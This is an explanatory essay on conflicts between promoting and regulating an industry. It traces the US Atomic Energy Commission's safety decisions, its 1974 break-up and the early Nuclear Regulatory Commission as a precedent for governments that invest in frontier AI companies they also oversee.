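# When a state both promotes and regulates an industry: the nuclear precedent and government stakes in frontier AI

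## What is the conflict between promoting and regulating an industry?

Governments often have a duty both to help an industry grow and to stop it from harming people. These duties conflict when a safety measure would slow growth, and a government that holds both may regulate more loosely than one that only regulates. The standard example is American nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted the industry and licensed its reactors from 1954 until Congress broke up the commission in 1974. The same concern now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some governments put money into companies that they also oversee.

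The AEC faced this conflict in 1956, when a group of utilities wanted to build a reactor of an advanced and little-tried design on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to say it could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners let construction begin rather than wait for better information. They required the company to settle the doubts before it started the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program" (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The program was the AEC's own, since Congress had told it to get a nuclear industry going. A delay that a pure regulator could have accepted therefore counted, for the AEC, as a failure at part of its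 job.

### Promotion and regulation

A promotional mandate is a legal or political duty to make an industry grow. It overlaps heavily with what economists call industrial policy, which the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) defines broadly as government intervention meant to improve the performance of key sectors in a structural way. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards for its mostly rich member states.)

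The AEC promoted nuclear power in several ways. It offered to do reactor research in its national laboratories, to pay fixed sums towards research by companies, and to lend them government-owned nuclear fuel without charging for its use for seven years. Liability was a harder problem, because private insurers would cover a reactor for only up to $60 million, which looked too little for a serious accident. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government stepped in. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government underwrote another $500 million. Nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage from an accident, and according to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry.

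Other governments have bought an industry's products, lent it money or taken shares in it. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) adds less obvious tools, including exemptions from antitrust law, arranged mergers and controls on foreign takeovers. Two related terms matter for AI. Co-investment means a state puts public money into a venture alongside private investors, through shares, loans, guarantees or infrastructure. A national champion is a company whose success the government treats as a national interest, whether or not the state owns shares in it.

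Industrial policy does not have to produce national champions. In 2009 the OECD secretariat advised keeping support as far from the market as possible. Its reasoning was that a state can build general capabilities without distorting competition, but the problems grow as support narrows to chosen sectors and firms. This advice concerned competition law, but it also applies to safety. When a regulator halts a company's product, a ministry that has spent years presenting that company as the country's future loses much more than one that has funded university research.

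A regulatory mandate is a duty to set and enforce limits on an industry in order to protect others. The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which states negotiated after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lists what this involves. It came into force in October 1996, according to the IAEA (the UN's nuclear agency). Article 7, in the Centre for International Law's text, requires each country to have safety rules, a licensing system with a ban on operating without a licence, inspections, and enforcement that can go as far as suspending or revoking the licence. The power to stop an activity conflicts most directly with promotion because suspending a licence can end a project, while rules and inspections cost the industry money.

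Some measures both promote and regulate an industry. Walker and Wellock describe the Price-Anderson Act as regulatory in its effect, because it secured compensation for accident victims, but largely promotional in its motive. It is therefore safer to look for the conflict in officials' duties than in the measures they use.

### Three levels of conflict

The simplest form is the single-agency conflict, in which one agency holds both mandates, as the AEC did. Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* uses the term multiple-purpose regulator for any agency that regulates and also has an important non-regulatory task. That task need not be promotion, so the category includes the Federal Reserve, which sets American monetary policy and supervises banks, and the former Minerals Management Service, which sold offshore drilling leases to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling.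 Reformers have two standard remedies. Internal separation divides the promotional staff from the regulatory staff within the agency. Structural separation gives the two jobs to different agencies, as Congress did in 1974 when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to oversee the nuclear industry and the Energy Research and Development Administration to support it.

Separate agencies can still have a common-superior conflict if they answer to the same minister or president. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was a distinct agency, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Critics blamed this arrangement for weak oversight, and the government responded by moving nuclear regulation to the Environment Ministry. The American response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was more limited. The Department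 of the Interior split the Minerals Management Service into three agencies, for leasing, safety and revenue, but, as Carrigan describes, it kept all three within the department. The Secretary of the Interior therefore still oversaw both the officials who wanted drilling and those who could stop it.

The conflict between promoting and regulating an industry is hard to avoid altogether. According to *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), almost every ministry is varied enough to have some mandate that competes with its regulatory work, and the number of missions falls only at lower levels, from ministry to agency to division. Splitting the two roles between separate bodies therefore moves the conflict up to whoever oversees both. Someone at that level has to hold both duties, since how much nuclear power a country wants is a proper question for elected politicians. The danger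 is that their preference will influence individual safety decisions.

Political pressure can reach a regulator in several ways, and appointments are the easiest to see. When President Reagan named a pro-industry general counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the agency's litigation fell almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when the counsel left. This happened even though nobody had given the commission a promotional mandate or changed its structure. The usual legal defence is removal protection, which allows a regulator's head to be dismissed only for stated causes. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars think an independent source of funds matters more, because politicians who control an agency's budget keep effective control of the agency.

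In an ownership conflict, the state owns part of the firm that it regulates. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised 2024) treats a company as state-owned if the state owns or controls it. A minority stake can be enough if shareholder agreements or special veto rights give the state decisive influence. The guidelines describe a state that makes policy, regulates the market and owns a company in it as both "a major market player and an arbitrator". They also mention that a regulator causes friction within the government when it takes enforcement action against a state-controlled company.

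The OECD's definition is based on control, which is too narrow for this question. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares and has no seat on its board may not control the company, yet it loses money if a regulator halts the company's main product. The same is true of a government that has guaranteed the company's loans. With a national champion, there may be no public money at stake, but the ministers who backed the company still risk their reputations.

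Now suppose that a country has all three conflicts. One agency both funds and licenses reactors, and the treasury owns a fifth of the main reactor builder. After a scandal, the legislature moves licensing to a new agency. This helps, because the licensing staff no longer have construction targets to meet. But the minister who appointed the old agency's head now appoints both heads and proposes both budgets, and the treasury still owns its shares. If the new regulator suspends the builder's licence, the loss appears in the public accounts, and the minister has to explain it to the cabinet. Protecting the regulator's head from removal or funding the regulator separately would reduce the minister's influence, but the conflict created by the shares would remain. To remove that conflict, the state would have to sell the shares or at least place them with an owner that has no say over the regulator.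 Selling them would not have resolved the old agency's conflict between funding reactors and licensing them.

International standards each address part of this conflict. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety calls for "effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, but it does not mention a minister who oversees both. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises recommend a clear separation of ownership from both market regulation and policy-making, but do not specify who appoints the regulator.

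### How the conflict differs from capture and from weighing costs

Regulatory capture, a label people often give to lenient regulators, is influence by the regulated industry that turns a regulator towards the industry's interests. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by the Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, under which regulation must turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". In a conflict of mandates, the pressure comes from the government. In the 1950s, for example, much of the nuclear industry was hesitant. Utilities worried about cost and risk, while the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC kept threatening to make the agency build reactors itself if private firms held back.

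A mandate to promote an industry can make regulatory capture harder to prove. Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket, a site about economics and politics, that one way to identify the public interest is to read it from the statutes Congress has passed. By that test, an agency looks captured if it bends its rules to suit an industry against the statute's purpose. But an agency whose statute tells it to encourage the industry, as the AEC's did, can favor it in the same way and claim to be obeying the law.

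Regulatory capture can occur without a promotional mandate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a concentrated industry has more resources than the diffuse public and more reason to use them. According to the paper, capture is likely to be stronger where technology changes fast, firms know far more than their regulators and resources are concentrated, and AI tools are a prime example. Capture does not require corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. That paper also predicts that groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, would put pressure on a central AI regulator. They would presumably push for stricter rules, so outside influence may not always favour the developers.

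Capture and conflicting mandates call for different remedies, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. After the Gulf oil spill, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the Minerals Management Service a striking case of capture. The Secretary of the Interior blamed its conflicting missions and broke it up. Splitting an agency does little about inspectors who are too friendly with oil companies, while keeping inspectors at a distance still leaves the agency with a duty to sell leases. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers treat a plausible story of capture as proof. The same complaint applies to stories about conflicting mandates, since the fact that an agency had two jobs does not show that one of them caused the failure.

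Every regulator considers costs, or ought to, and doing so is not a conflict of mandates. Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires regulation to be separated from promotion, lets a country consider its wider energy supply and the economic impact when it decides how soon to shut an old plant that it cannot make safe. Carrigan and Poole observe that an agency can fold benefits and costs into the single goal of writing efficient rules, though it could just as easily treat them as two goals. A promotional mandate gives the agency a stake in the outcome. An ordinary regulator deciding whether to delay a reactor weighs the owner's losses and the lost electricity against the reduced risk. An agency that must also show a growing industry has a further reason to avoid the delay, regardless of whether the delay is worth its cost to the public. The two kinds of reasoning can be hard to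 tell apart in practice, since officials will describe both as balance.

### Why states combine the roles

Legislatures keep creating this conflict, though in the AEC's case they did consider the alternative. After the 1956 permit, Senator Anderson had his committee's staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. In a new field, most of the experts are busy building the technology, and a regulator without them would have trouble judging a safety case.

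Shared information is another reason to keep the two roles together. When Congress debated the Federal Reserve's structure in 2010, the Fed's former and serving chairmen argued that supervising banks gave it data it needed to set monetary policy, and that its central bank work made it a better supervisor. Congress let the Fed keep supervising large banks, but added a vice chairman for supervision and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own rules and budget. Carrigan distinguishes between goals and tasks. Two goals can be in tension while the tasks that serve them help each other. For example, people who test a reactor design for a development program learn things a safety inspector would want to know. Keeping such tasks in one agency also spares the government some duplicated work and some disputes over jurisdiction.

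States are also often in a hurry. Forecasts in the early 1950s did not show an immediate American need for nuclear electricity, but officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953, one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race" with high stakes. A shortage of experts can ease with time, and separate agencies can agree to share data. Haste is harder to address by reorganising agencies, because a government that believes it is in a race has the same motive to pressure a separate regulator as it has to pressure one that also promotes the industry.

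## How did the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional duty affect its safety decisions?

The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power affected how long it was willing to wait for proof of safety more than whether it cared about safety. In several disputes between 1956 and 1973, its own experts pointed to a hazard, and its leaders accepted that the question was open but chose the course that kept reactors on schedule. It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the agency's statute rather than to Cold War politics and the newness of the technology.

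### Three tasks and a race

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic energy, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies. The agency then had to continue the weapons program, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

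The "nuclear power race" behind the 1954 Act was largely a contest for allies. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who used the phrase, feared that countries short of energy would align with the Soviet Union if it developed nuclear power first. President Eisenhower had another motive. In December 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, he told the United Nations that the force behind such weapons could become a great benefit to mankind. For both aims, the United States soon needed working reactors to show other countries.

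Much of the pressure came from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was the AEC's only oversight committee and could usually win Congress's support. In 1956, two of the committee's Democrats introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants. The bill failed narrowly. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, preferred to leave construction to private companies, so he needed to show that they were making progress. His colleague Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry just as it was starting.

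The AEC's licensing procedure let companies start building plants while safety questions remained open. A company first applied for a construction permit and then, once it had built the plant, for a licence to load fuel and run it. To grant the permit, the AEC needed only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and operate the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. Officials knew that this approach was debatable, but they saw no alternative, Walker and Wellock write, given the state of the technology and the commitment to develop it quickly.

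### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

The Power Reactor Development Company, the group of utilities behind the Lake Erie plant, applied for its permit in January 1956. It wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as quickly as it uses up its fuel. Liquid sodium would cool the core. Sodium carries heat away very well, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

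The AEC's experience with breeders came from a small experimental reactor in Idaho, which produced less than two megawatts of electricity. The company planned a 100-megawatt plant. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, but under some conditions the reaction in the Idaho reactor grew stronger. In November 1955, scientists were investigating this when an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two shutdown methods. The incident lasted about two seconds, and part of the core melted.

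Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* follows the company's application through the AEC's internal records. The outside advisers sent their report on 6 June 1956. They found too little information to vouch for the reactor at that site, and they doubted that anyone could complete the missing experiments before the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its own breeder research. The report thus criticized the agency as well as the applicant, and it stunned AEC officials.

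The advisers did not all agree on how serious the problem was. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led their subcommittee on the reactor, was fairly confident that experiments would settle the questions they had listed. He was more concerned that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced "serious surprises", often from details that had looked trivial. Yet Brooks did not tell the AEC to refuse the permit. He thought the advisers should take the most cautious view of the danger, and the commissioners should then decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the program's importance to the country.

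The dispute became public by accident. On 28 June, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, Clarence Cannon, accused the private companies of making no progress and suggested that this one did not intend to build its reactor soon. Strauss replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony. His agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. Murray testified the next day and read the advisers' conclusions into the record to argue for a larger research budget. He was also worried about safety, and that same day he went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee.

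Anderson asked for the full report. AEC officials regarded it as internal advice and feared that releasing it would make advisers and applicants less candid. They offered the Joint Committee a copy if it would keep the contents confidential, but the committee refused. They would not give a copy to the governor of Michigan, even though the reactor would be built in his state.

The company promised to carry out many of the tests that the advisers wanted, and the AEC's regulatory staff recommended a permit. Harold Price, who led the staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the known safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them. Murray asked the advisers' chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether their view had changed since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted against the permit. Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted for it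 on 2 August, while the fifth commissioner was absent because of illness. Vance argued that delay would damage the program, but he also thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and said that the AEC would otherwise have refused the permit.

This is good evidence that the promotional duty affected the decision, since Vance cited the program as a reason for departing from normal practice. It is weaker evidence that the commissioners overrode their experts. A week later, McCullough told his fellow advisers that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it now clearly intended to tie its breeder research to the project. He called the result a happy solution for the time being.

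The AEC's critics had mixed motives too. Anderson accused the agency of secret proceedings, and Representative Chet Holifield called Strauss reckless. But Holifield had co-sponsored the failed bill for six government reactors, and Murray was the only commissioner who supported that bill. The Joint Committee objected to how the AEC handled this reactor, but it did not want fewer reactors.

On 31 August 1956, three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit. They questioned the reactor's safety, the company's finances and the legality of the AEC's conduct. The AEC held hearings and upheld its own decision in 1959. *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, describes how a federal appeals court then set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it on 12 June 1961 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*, because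 the permit allowed the company to build the plant but not to run it. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical*, a dissent that Justice Black joined, Justice Douglas argued that the text of the 1954 Act treated a construction permit as a licence, required a finding of adequate safety for licences, and set no separate safety test for a later stage.

Whichever reading of the Act was right, leaving the safety finding until the end makes it harder to refuse an operating licence. Refusal means writing off a finished plant, and the agency must explain why it allowed construction. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the company had filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium.

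The 1956 permit did not save as much time as the commissioners had hoped. The company had expected to start up in 1959 or 1960, but the reactor, by then called Fermi 1, did not sustain a chain reaction until August 1963. It received its licence for high-power operation in December 1965, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release reached the surroundings. The reactor restarted almost four years later.

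Nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about a quarter of the other had melted, according to *Meltdown Proof*, a page by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry. The cause was close to what Brooks had feared. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, explains that the builders had added the zirconium in 1959 to limit the damage from a complete loss of coolant. This safety feature caused the accident that halted the plant. The accident supports Brooks's case for a prototype, though a prototype without that late addition would not have revealed the fault. It does not show that the commissioners were wrong about the danger to the public, since the radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

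### The price of insurance

The AEC's opponents in Congress used its promotional duty against it. The agency badly wanted the Price-Anderson Act and its $500 million of public insurance. Private insurers were already offering more cover for each reactor than they offered any other American industry, but the chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel at its planned Indian Point plant near New York City until the insurance question was settled.

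Anderson attached three reforms to the bill. They made the safety advisers a statutory body, required the AEC to publish their reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because a fight might have delayed the insurance. Congress passed the package in August 1957, and after that the AEC could no longer withhold a report like the one on Lagoona Beach.

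The reforms came from the same staff study that had advised against separate agencies. The study cited a shortage of qualified people, which was real and persisted. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold. A separate agency would have had the same applications to review and would still have had to find qualified reviewers, though it might have argued harder for money to hire them.

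### Separate offices under the same commissioners

The AEC tried to separate regulation from promotion within the agency. In 1961, it took the regulatory staff away from the general manager, who ran its development programs, and put them under a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963, it moved them from the headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. But the same five commissioners were still responsible for both regulation and promotion, as well as for weapons.

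The AEC's internal separation of regulation from development also left most of the money with development. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) compared the AEC's spending on regulating the nuclear industry with its spending on developing civilian reactors. In 1969, regulation received $9 million of the combined $239 million, or 3.8 percent. Its share had risen to 14 percent by 1974, when 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees worked in regulation. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". A low share does not by itself show poor regulation, because building experimental reactors costs far more than reviewing applications.

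Control over safety research is more telling. The regulatory staff had no research arm of their own when they reviewed the Lagoona Beach reactor in 1956, and they still had none in 1974. An office on the development side managed the AEC's safety research, and contractors did most of it in the agency's laboratories. A regulator in this position has no way to ensure that the experiments it asks for are performed.

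The conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power became serious in the late 1960s, when orders for plants surged. Utilities bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new reactors were to produce 800 megawatts or more, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200. All of them were cooled by ordinary water. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it could melt if a large pipe broke and the water escaped. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material if that happened. In 1967, an AEC task force concluded that the containment of a large plant might fail after a meltdown. Protecting the public now depended on preventing a meltdown, which required the emergency system that pumped in replacement water to work.

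Nobody had properly tested such a system. The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a reactor in Idaho to test one, but poor management, a design change and a shortage of funds kept delaying it. According to Walker and Wellock, the agency took money from this project and other safety research on water-cooled reactors and spent it on developing breeders. The outside advisers and the regulatory staff complained. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman at the time, regarded the breeder as a national priority because it promised almost unlimited energy, and the Joint Committee was just as keen.

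This diversion is stronger evidence of a conflict than the 1956 permit. In 1956, the commissioners had to judge the risk on little evidence, and a cautious regulator might conceivably have reached the same judgment. In the later case, the development program took money from experiments that would have improved the evidence. The regulatory staff had their own director and building by then, but that separation was not enough to prevent the diversion.

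### The core cooling tests

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not show that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But it contradicted the engineers' predictions and cast doubt on the calculations behind plants the AEC had already licensed.

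The news came at a bad time for the AEC. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, opponents were contesting several new plants, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. The agency tried to keep the tests quiet and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. A special task force began to study the problem, but the commissioners issued interim standards for emergency cooling in June 1971, before the task force had finished. Seaborg also asked the White House budget office, for the first time, for more money for safety research on water-cooled reactors.

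The interim standards were more than public relations, because they effectively capped the heat a reactor could produce and would force some utilities to run their plants at lower power. The regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously and believed existing designs were basically sound. But the AEC chose its timetable to protect licensing, and outsiders noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts but were not as alarmed.

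The agency then held a single set of public hearings on emergency cooling, hoping to avoid repeating the argument in every licensing case. The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, taking up 135 days and producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Witnesses revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the interim standards, and newspapers reported the dispute on their front pages. The hearings led to small but important improvements in the final rule, which the AEC announced in December 1973. But they probably hurt the agency's reputation more than openly admitting doubt in early 1971 would have.

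### Warm rivers and Calvert Cliffs

The AEC's promotional duty also affected how broadly it interpreted its duty to regulate. Nuclear plants used steam less efficiently than coal plants and released more warm water into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. During the 1960s, members of Congress and other agencies urged the AEC to address this. It replied that the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to give it the authority it lacked, the AEC opposed their bills unless coal and other fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would otherwise become less competitive. A body with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had little reason to turn down the authority while it waited for others to regulate coal, even though equal treatment is a reasonable principle.

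A similar dispute followed the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental impact of their activities. The AEC proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments rather than make its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if somebody raised them, and not until March 1971. The AEC chose this approach partly because applications were already overwhelming its staff, but mainly because it worried that environmental reviews would delay licences.

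Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court. On 23 July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The AEC had been trying to save time, but because the ruling applied to licensing generally, utilities with nearly finished plants now faced long delays.

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October 1971, he told a meeting of industrial groups in Florida that they should not expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and that its job was mainly to act as a referee. Congress had not changed the 1954 Act, so a new chairman could evidently move the agency some way from promotion on his own authority, and a later one could move it back. Many environmentalists welcomed the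 speech but continued to contest licences, and the core cooling hearings soon gave them more material.

### How far the promotional duty explains the record

The fullest defence of the AEC comes from historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's licensing staff. Walker, writing both alone and with Mazuzan, emphasises that the NRC placed no restrictions on their conclusions, and their accounts are hardly flattering to the AEC. The accounts still deserve some caution because a regulator paid for them.

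On this account, the AEC's officials took safety seriously. They expected that a bad accident could destroy the industry, so they saw protecting the public as part of making it succeed. Their first radiation rules followed the recommendations of the leading expert body. They required backup equipment, assumed the worst probable conditions in assessing accidents, and informally kept reactors out of city centres. In June 1971, they proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants about a hundredfold, over the industry's protests, although most plants already released only a few percent of the old limit or less. Utilities did not find the agency lenient. The average construction permit review grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

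Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important. Officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve a safety problem than that somebody would build a reactor. This explanation fits the evidence better than indifference to accidents, but it is a weak defence. An industry's schedule has deadlines, while an unanswered safety question has none until something goes wrong, so an agency that always attends to the more urgent task will keep postponing the safety question, even if its officials sincerely consider the two tasks equally important.

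The AEC had reasons to hurry besides its statute. The Joint Committee and utilities facing power shortages would have pressed any regulator that was holding up reactors. In the 1950s, engineers also had too little operating experience to write general standards, whichever agency employed them. No purely regulatory American agency faced the same industry in the same years, so there is no direct comparison. The effect of the promotional duty is clearest where the AEC acted on behalf of its own breeder reactor program, a motive that an agency without such a program would not have had. The AEC moved money to the breeder and kept the 1971 tests quiet to protect the breeder's funding.

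### The motives for the 1974 Act

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their complaint and the search for new sources of energy both contributed to its break-up. In 1971, Nixon proposed to merge much of the government's work on natural resources into one department, which would have left the AEC's operations largely as they were. He proposed a separate regulator only in June 1973, as part of a plan to turn the AEC's laboratories into the core of a research agency for every kind of energy. The Arab oil embargo began that October. On 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency on its own, without the larger reorganisation, so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy sooner.

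The separation of regulation from promotion was partly meant to help the industry. Walker and Wellock explain that Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Support for a split therefore grew among people who thought the AEC too lax and people who thought it too slow. The AEC also asked for the separation in 1973. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), when the budget office recommended the final bill to President Ford, it listed the bill's purposes as consolidating energy research, separating regulation from promotion, and creating a council to coordinate energy policy, in that order.

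Concern about the conflict had more influence on the details. The administration's bill would have kept the AEC's regulatory division intact under a new name, and existing commissioners would not have needed new Senate approval. The regulator would also have depended on the new research agency or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations considered this an incomplete separation, so it gave the regulator a research office with its own staff and guaranteed access to the research agency's laboratories. Environmental groups worried that the research agency would favour nuclear power over other energy sources. Almost 6,000 of its roughly 7,100 permanent staff were to come from the AEC, so the committee added a provision that no technology should receive unwarranted priority.

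The House approved the final version of the Energy Reorganization Act by 372 votes to 1 on 9 October 1974 (Voteview, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*). Ford signed it two days later, and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration, under a single administrator, took over both the AEC's weapons work and its reactor development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had five members and separate offices for reactors, nuclear materials and research. For the first year, the budget office expected the research agency to have about $4.2 billion and the regulator about $140 million.

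## Did the 1974 split produce an independent nuclear regulator?

The 1974 split gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the final say on reactor safety and left it with no reactor program of its own to protect. But the same people did the work, with the same beliefs about accidents, and the split could not free the agency from the authority of Congress and the president. Since 2024, both have used that authority to push the NRC towards helping the industry grow.

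### A new agency with the old staff

In January 1975, 6,320 AEC employees went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and 1,970 to the NRC, according to Buck, a historian at the Energy Department. Those who went to the NRC had already been doing regulatory work, and they kept using the AEC's rules and two-step licences. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and Marcus Rowden, another of its first five members, had been the AEC's general counsel.

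The split changed who could overrule the staff. The AEC's commissioners had also run its development programs, whereas the NRC's were responsible only for regulation. Walker and Wellock judge that this made it harder for development priorities to override a safety decision. The law also limited each party to three of the five seats and allowed the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the president could choose which member served as chairman and change that choice at any time.

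The promotional side changed at least as much. The new research agency had to work on every kind of energy, and in October 1977 it became part of the Department of Energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the same year. Nuclear power therefore lost its most devoted supporters in Washington at about the time it gained a separate regulator. This makes it hard to say how much each change contributed to the industry's later decline.

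The NRC inherited a study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 on how likely a severe reactor accident was. It released the final version in October 1975, with a summary that described the risks as very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics inside and outside the agency objected that the study's own data did not support this. In January 1979, more than three years after the release, the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary. The AEC would probably have found this even harder to do, since it had tried to keep its failed cooling tests quiet in 1971.

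### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not make clear what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days. Very little radioactivity escaped, and two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

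The AEC had spent years arguing about whether emergency cooling could cope with a break in a large pipe. This accident began with a small mechanical fault that the operators made much worse, a possibility that neither the AEC nor the NRC had examined closely. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the rest of the industry. The NRC's staff had brought the AEC's assumptions about accidents with them, and the new statute did not correct those assumptions. There is no sign here that officials chose to favour the companies.

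President Carter's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It criticised the NRC's handling of "generic" problems, meaning those that affected many plants. Once the NRC labelled a problem generic, individual applicants no longer had to solve it to get a licence, so the label became a convenient way to postpone hard questions. The AEC had postponed such questions to protect its reactor programs, and the NRC was still postponing them even though it had no such programs.

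The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. Rogovin's team was more concerned with management than with promotion, and concluded that the agency was barely managed. Both his inquiry and Kemeny's recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Kemeny's inquiry had found promotional habits in an independent agency, but it proposed letting the president dismiss the administrator at will because it considered divided leadership the greater danger. Carter kept the five commissioners but, in 1980, gave the chairman more authority over the staff and in emergencies.

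The reforms that changed daily practice had little to do with the agency's structure. The NRC tightened operator training and testing, promoted the use of simulators, and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site. A new office reviewed reports from operating plants to spot recurring faults. Owners had to prepare evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. The NRC also stopped granting operating licences after the accident and did not issue another for full power until August 1980. A combined agency could have done all this, although it would have had to explain the licensing pause to its own reactor developers.

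Complaints of leniency continued. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, spent two years examining the NRC's data. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), its report, accused the agency of giving way to the industry for nearly twenty years and leaving serious safety problems unresolved, including some the agency itself had ranked as high priority. POGO exists to find fault with government, and the many unresolved problems might partly reflect how hard they were to solve. A case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio provides more specific evidence.

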